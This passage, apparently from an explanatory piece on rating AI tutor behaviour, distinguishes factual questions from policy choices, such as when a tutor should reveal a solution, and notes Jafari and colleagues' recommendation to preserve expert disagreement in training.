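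Other questions have no correct answer. Two lecturers may agree on every fact about the list bug and still disagree about whether the tutor should reveal the solution after one failed attempt or three. More ratings would show how many lecturers hold each view, but someone would still have to choose the policy. Once the college has chosen one, the lecturers can label whether the tutor revealed the solution too early, even if some of them would have preferred a different rule. Where the college doesn't need a single rule, Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve experts' disagreements instead of averaging them.
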